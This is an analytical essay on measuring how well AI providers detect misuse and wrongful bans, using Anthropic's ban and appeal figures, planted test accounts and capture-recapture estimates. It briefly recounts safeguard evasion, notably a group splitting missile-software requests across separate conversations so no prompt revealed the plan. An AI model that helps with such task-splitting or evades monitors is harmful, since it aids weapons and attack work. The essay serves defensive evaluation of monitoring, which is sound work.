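Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's latest figures, for the first half of 2026. An earlier edition, updated in January, gives the bans for the second half of 2025. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page by No AI Lockout, which campaigns against account lockouts, reproduces the appeals and reversals for that period. The earliest figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

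| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. The number of bans doubled over the next six months and rose almost eightfold in the six months after that.

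The figure could have risen eightfold without an eightfold rise in misuse. Anthropic gained users, may have changed its monitors, and may have dealt with waves of automatically created accounts. The page's description of the figure also changed. Until August 2025, it mentioned only violations of the usage policy, but since January 2026 it has also mentioned breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries. Someone who opened an account in an unsupported country and asked only for homework help may therefore be among the 11.4 million.

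The number of banned accounts is also not the number of offenders. A fraudster banned from 1,000 accounts adds 1,000 to the figure, while a person whom Anthropic warned five times but never banned adds nothing. To show how well it deals with repeat offenders, a provider would have to publish how many actors it thinks are behind the banned accounts, how many violations each committed before the ban, and how many came back.

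### Why reversals do not measure wrongful bans

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of the total. Users did not appeal 96.5% of the bans, so the reversal rate can't show what share of all bans were wrong.

If everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, there were 42,000 wrongful bans. If people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as people who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between. Someone who runs 1,000 spam accounts has little reason to appeal every ban, but some innocent people don't appeal either. They may not know they can, or may not think a free account is worth the trouble. Anthropic's form also requires them to log in to the banned account, which they can't do if a thief has changed the password.

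Appeal decisions can be wrong too. Suppose reviewers restore the accounts of 60% of the innocent people who appeal and 2% of the guilty people who appeal. Then 42,000 reversals would mean that about 59,000 innocent people appealed. About 35,000 of them would get their accounts back and 24,000 would not, while the other 7,000 reversals would go to offenders. Other error rates would fit the same total equally well.

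Changes in the reversal rate are a little more informative. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. We would expect this if more of the bans were wrong. However, Anthropic may have become more lenient, or its reviewers may have got better at recognising mistakes. Some of the reversals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

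A provider can estimate how many unappealed bans were wrongful by having fresh reviewers judge a random sample of them. If the reviewers found 20 wrongful bans in a sample of 1,000, the estimate for Anthropic's 11 million unappealed bans would be about 220,000, with a plausible range of 135,000 to 340,000. That range is far narrower than 42,000 to 1.2 million. The provider should also give the reviewers some bans known to be correct and some known to be mistaken, to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

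Public complaints are a poor measure of wrongful bans, because a complaint doesn't establish that a ban was wrong, or even that it happened. One widely shared post on X showed a notice that Anthropic had banned and reported a Claude user. Anthropic said the notice wasn't real, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real*. No AI Lockout argues that an appeal should bring a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access, and that people without a public following can only submit a form and get no reply. Those demands are reasonable, although an offender can also learn from a detailed reason what to avoid next time.

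### What published cases leave out

Anthropic also publishes studies of selected offenders. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It scores each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

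The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, citing more requests for work inside networks they have already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose each half-year had 1,000 low-risk actors and 1,000 riskier ones, and Anthropic caught 40% of the low-risk actors in both periods but went from catching 20% of the riskier ones to catching 51%. It would have caught 400 low-risk and 200 riskier actors in the first half-year, and 400 and 510 in the second. The riskier share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. The evidence on network intrusions makes a real change more likely, but the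 monitors may have got better at finding those too.

The study also has no innocent accounts for comparison. About 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but a provider can't tell whether using it makes an account more suspicious without knowing what share of innocent accounts use it too.

Among the offenders, the number of different techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27. The actor with the maximum score, who ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk actors used more. The campaign stood out because an AI agent carried out many stages of the attack by itself. A provider that ranks offenders by the number of techniques they use would therefore place some low-risk actors above the most dangerous one.

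Because the score is a sum, an account can score highly with no sign of bad intent. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a working attack tool. They want staff to see such cases, and the score suits that purpose, but it would be a bad basis for a ban because a high score doesn't prove guilt.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse, so they can show how detection fails but not how often. In one case, a criminal used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

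unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes others. A group in northern Yemen divided work on missile software among separate conversations, so that no single prompt revealed the plan. Safeguards blocked some of its requests and let others through, though Anthropic found no evidence that the group built a working weapon. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned him, the system was running on local models and no longer needed Claude, so the ban had no effect on it.

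Both cases would count as successful detections in a table of bans. A provider should also record how much an offender had obtained before the provider acted.

In the report's five biology cases, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not establish that any of them meant harm. If investigators have read everything and still can't decide whether a case is a violation, it doesn't clearly count as either a correct flag or a mistaken one. A provider that reports error rates should give the number of undecided cases separately. If reviewers confirm 60 of 100 flags, clear 20 and can't decide on 20, precision could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

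### Auditing unflagged accounts and planting test accounts

Appeals can expose some wrongful bans, but they don't reveal offenders who were never caught, because those offenders have no ban to appeal. A provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on its monitor to find out how many offenders it misses.

The most direct way to measure missed actors is to read a random sample of accounts that the monitor never flagged. Because missed actors are rare, reviewers will usually find none, so it helps to divide the accounts by monitor score before sampling. For example, if 10 million accounts were never flagged and 10,000 of them came close to the threshold, reviewers could read 500 of those and 500 of the rest.

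| Group | Accounts | Read | Offenders found | Estimate of missed offenders | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 30–230 |
| All others | 9.99 million | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0–60,000 |

The audit gives good evidence that the monitor misses about 100 offenders near the threshold, which would help the provider decide whether to lower it. It gives almost no information about the remaining accounts. To reduce the upper limit on missed offenders in that group to 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of those accounts and find no offenders.

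Planted accounts avoid that problem because the provider knows the right answer in advance. Staff open accounts, break the rules repeatedly according to a script, and track what happens to each account. The reviewers must not know which accounts are plants. Suppose that staff plant 50 such accounts, of which the monitor flags 45, reviewers confirm 36 and the provider bans 30. The estimated recall of the whole process is 60%, but with only 50 plants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. The reviewers missed nine accounts and the monitor missed five, so improving the monitor alone would have a limited effect.

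The same method can test whether bans keep users out. Staff can ban 40 test accounts and then try to return with new email addresses, sometimes on the same device and sometimes on a different one. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's systems failed to keep a banned user from returning, and such a test might have revealed the weakness before the attack.

The people who write scripts for planted accounts will think of tricks the provider already knows about, which are the ones its monitor is most likely to catch. The planted accounts are also new, so they lack the years of ordinary use that might hide a real offender's violations. The provider should therefore treat the measured recall as an optimistic estimate, and add each newly discovered trick to the scripts.

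Planted innocent accounts, such as one that asks what a security teacher would ask, can reveal wrongful flags. They can expose an obvious fault in the monitor, but there are far too few of them to measure the rate of wrongful bans.

### Capture–recapture with outside tips

Outsiders sometimes notice offenders whom the monitor missed. A victim reports a scam, another company shares a list, or the police release a name, as they did in Tumbler Ridge. A provider can compare these tips with its own findings to estimate how many offenders both it and the outsiders have missed.

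To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. They then catch more and check what share of the second catch is marked. If half of it is, they probably marked half the fish in the lake.

Suppose that monitoring finds 200 actors who repeatedly broke the rules, that outside tips lead to 60, and that 30 actors are on both lists. Monitoring had found 30 of the 60 actors in the tips, so its recall is about 50%. If its 200 actors are half of the total, the total is 400. The general formula is

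estimated total = found by monitoring × found by tips / found by both

which here is 200 × 60 / 30 = 400. The two lists together contain 200 + 60 − 30 = 230 different actors, so about 170 remain unseen.

Because the overlap is only 30, chance alone could plausibly put the total anywhere between about 300 and 480, which leaves between 75 and 250 unseen.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two sources are independent. If an offender sends crude scam messages to thousands of people, the monitor is more likely to flag him and someone is also more likely to report him. In the next example, 100 actors are blatant and 600 are subtle.

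| Actors | True number | Found by monitoring | Found by tips | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 80 | 30 | 24 |
| Subtle | 600 | 120 | 30 | 6 |
| All | 700 | 200 | 60 | 30 |

The bottom row contains the same 200, 60 and 30 as before, so the formula again gives 400. But the true total is 700, and 470 actors are unseen instead of 170. Blatant offenders appear on both lists so often that the formula overestimates the share of actors the monitor catches. If the provider can sort the actors it has found into blatant and subtle, which is seldom so easy with real offenders, it can apply the formula to each group separately. This gives 80 × 30 / 24 = 100 blatant actors and 120 × 30 / 6 = 600 subtle ones, which add up to the true total.

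Record-keeping can cause the same error. If a tip prompts an investigation and staff then log the case as found by monitoring, it will appear on both lists even though the monitor missed it. The provider should record which source came first and whether the second would have found the actor without the first.

Other mistakes inflate the estimate. Suppose that 10 of the 30 shared actors used different accounts in the two lists and nobody linked them. The apparent overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 600. Banning offenders quickly also inflates the estimate, because someone banned on the first day never has a victim who could report them.

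The overlap between two sources can't be used to estimate how many cases both missed if the sources look for different things. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material from software that recognises known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. An image is by definition either known or new, so the two methods would have no overlap however many images both missed.

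Both lists may miss someone who works alone and harms nobody until the end. Capture–recapture can't count offenders whom neither source could have found, so its estimate is best read as a minimum, provided the lists are matched well. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automatic detection and a way for users to report violations, so the company has the two lists it would need. If it published their overlap for each kind of violation, outsiders would learn more than they do from the total number of bans.

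### The privacy objection

Almost every improvement in this section requires someone to read more private conversations. An audit of 30,000 unflagged accounts exposes the chats of 30,000 people who were not under suspicion, nearly all of them innocent. Lowering the threshold for review exposes more. Some people will stop asking chatbots for help with their health, their marriages or their worst thoughts if they expect a stranger to read what they write.

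Florida's law on written threats applies only if another person may view the message. The woman in the Florida case says she was writing a diary, and it is for the courts to decide whether a chat with an AI system meets that condition. A threat that mentions a real target and a new gun is a good reason to worry. But many people write violent things in private without meaning them, and a reviewer with only the transcript can't easily tell them apart from those who do.

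Providers reply that software does most of the reading and that people see only what it escalates. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* reports that a reviewer in the Florida case became involved only after the safety systems had flagged the entry. Anthropic says it shares user information in limited emergencies, to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI cites privacy as one reason it sets a high bar for referrals. The arrangements described in the first section, in which business customers hold the encryption keys, go further and prevent staff from reading the text at all.

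This reply is only partly convincing. Automatic screening greatly reduces how many people's chats a stranger reads, but when offenders are rare, most of those people are still innocent. Consumers also don't get the encryption keys. British Columbia and Florida have both sued OpenAI over shootings, and a company that fears such lawsuits has an obvious reason to report more users to the police, since someone who gets a pointless police visit is much less likely to sue.

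A provider can make measurement less intrusive. It can start with planted accounts, which expose nobody. For random audits, it can remove names, show reviewers only the part of a transcript they need, and allow action only on serious, confirmed violations. It should also publish how many accounts its staff read and in how many of those they found no violation. Users could then judge how much privacy they are giving up for each offender caught.
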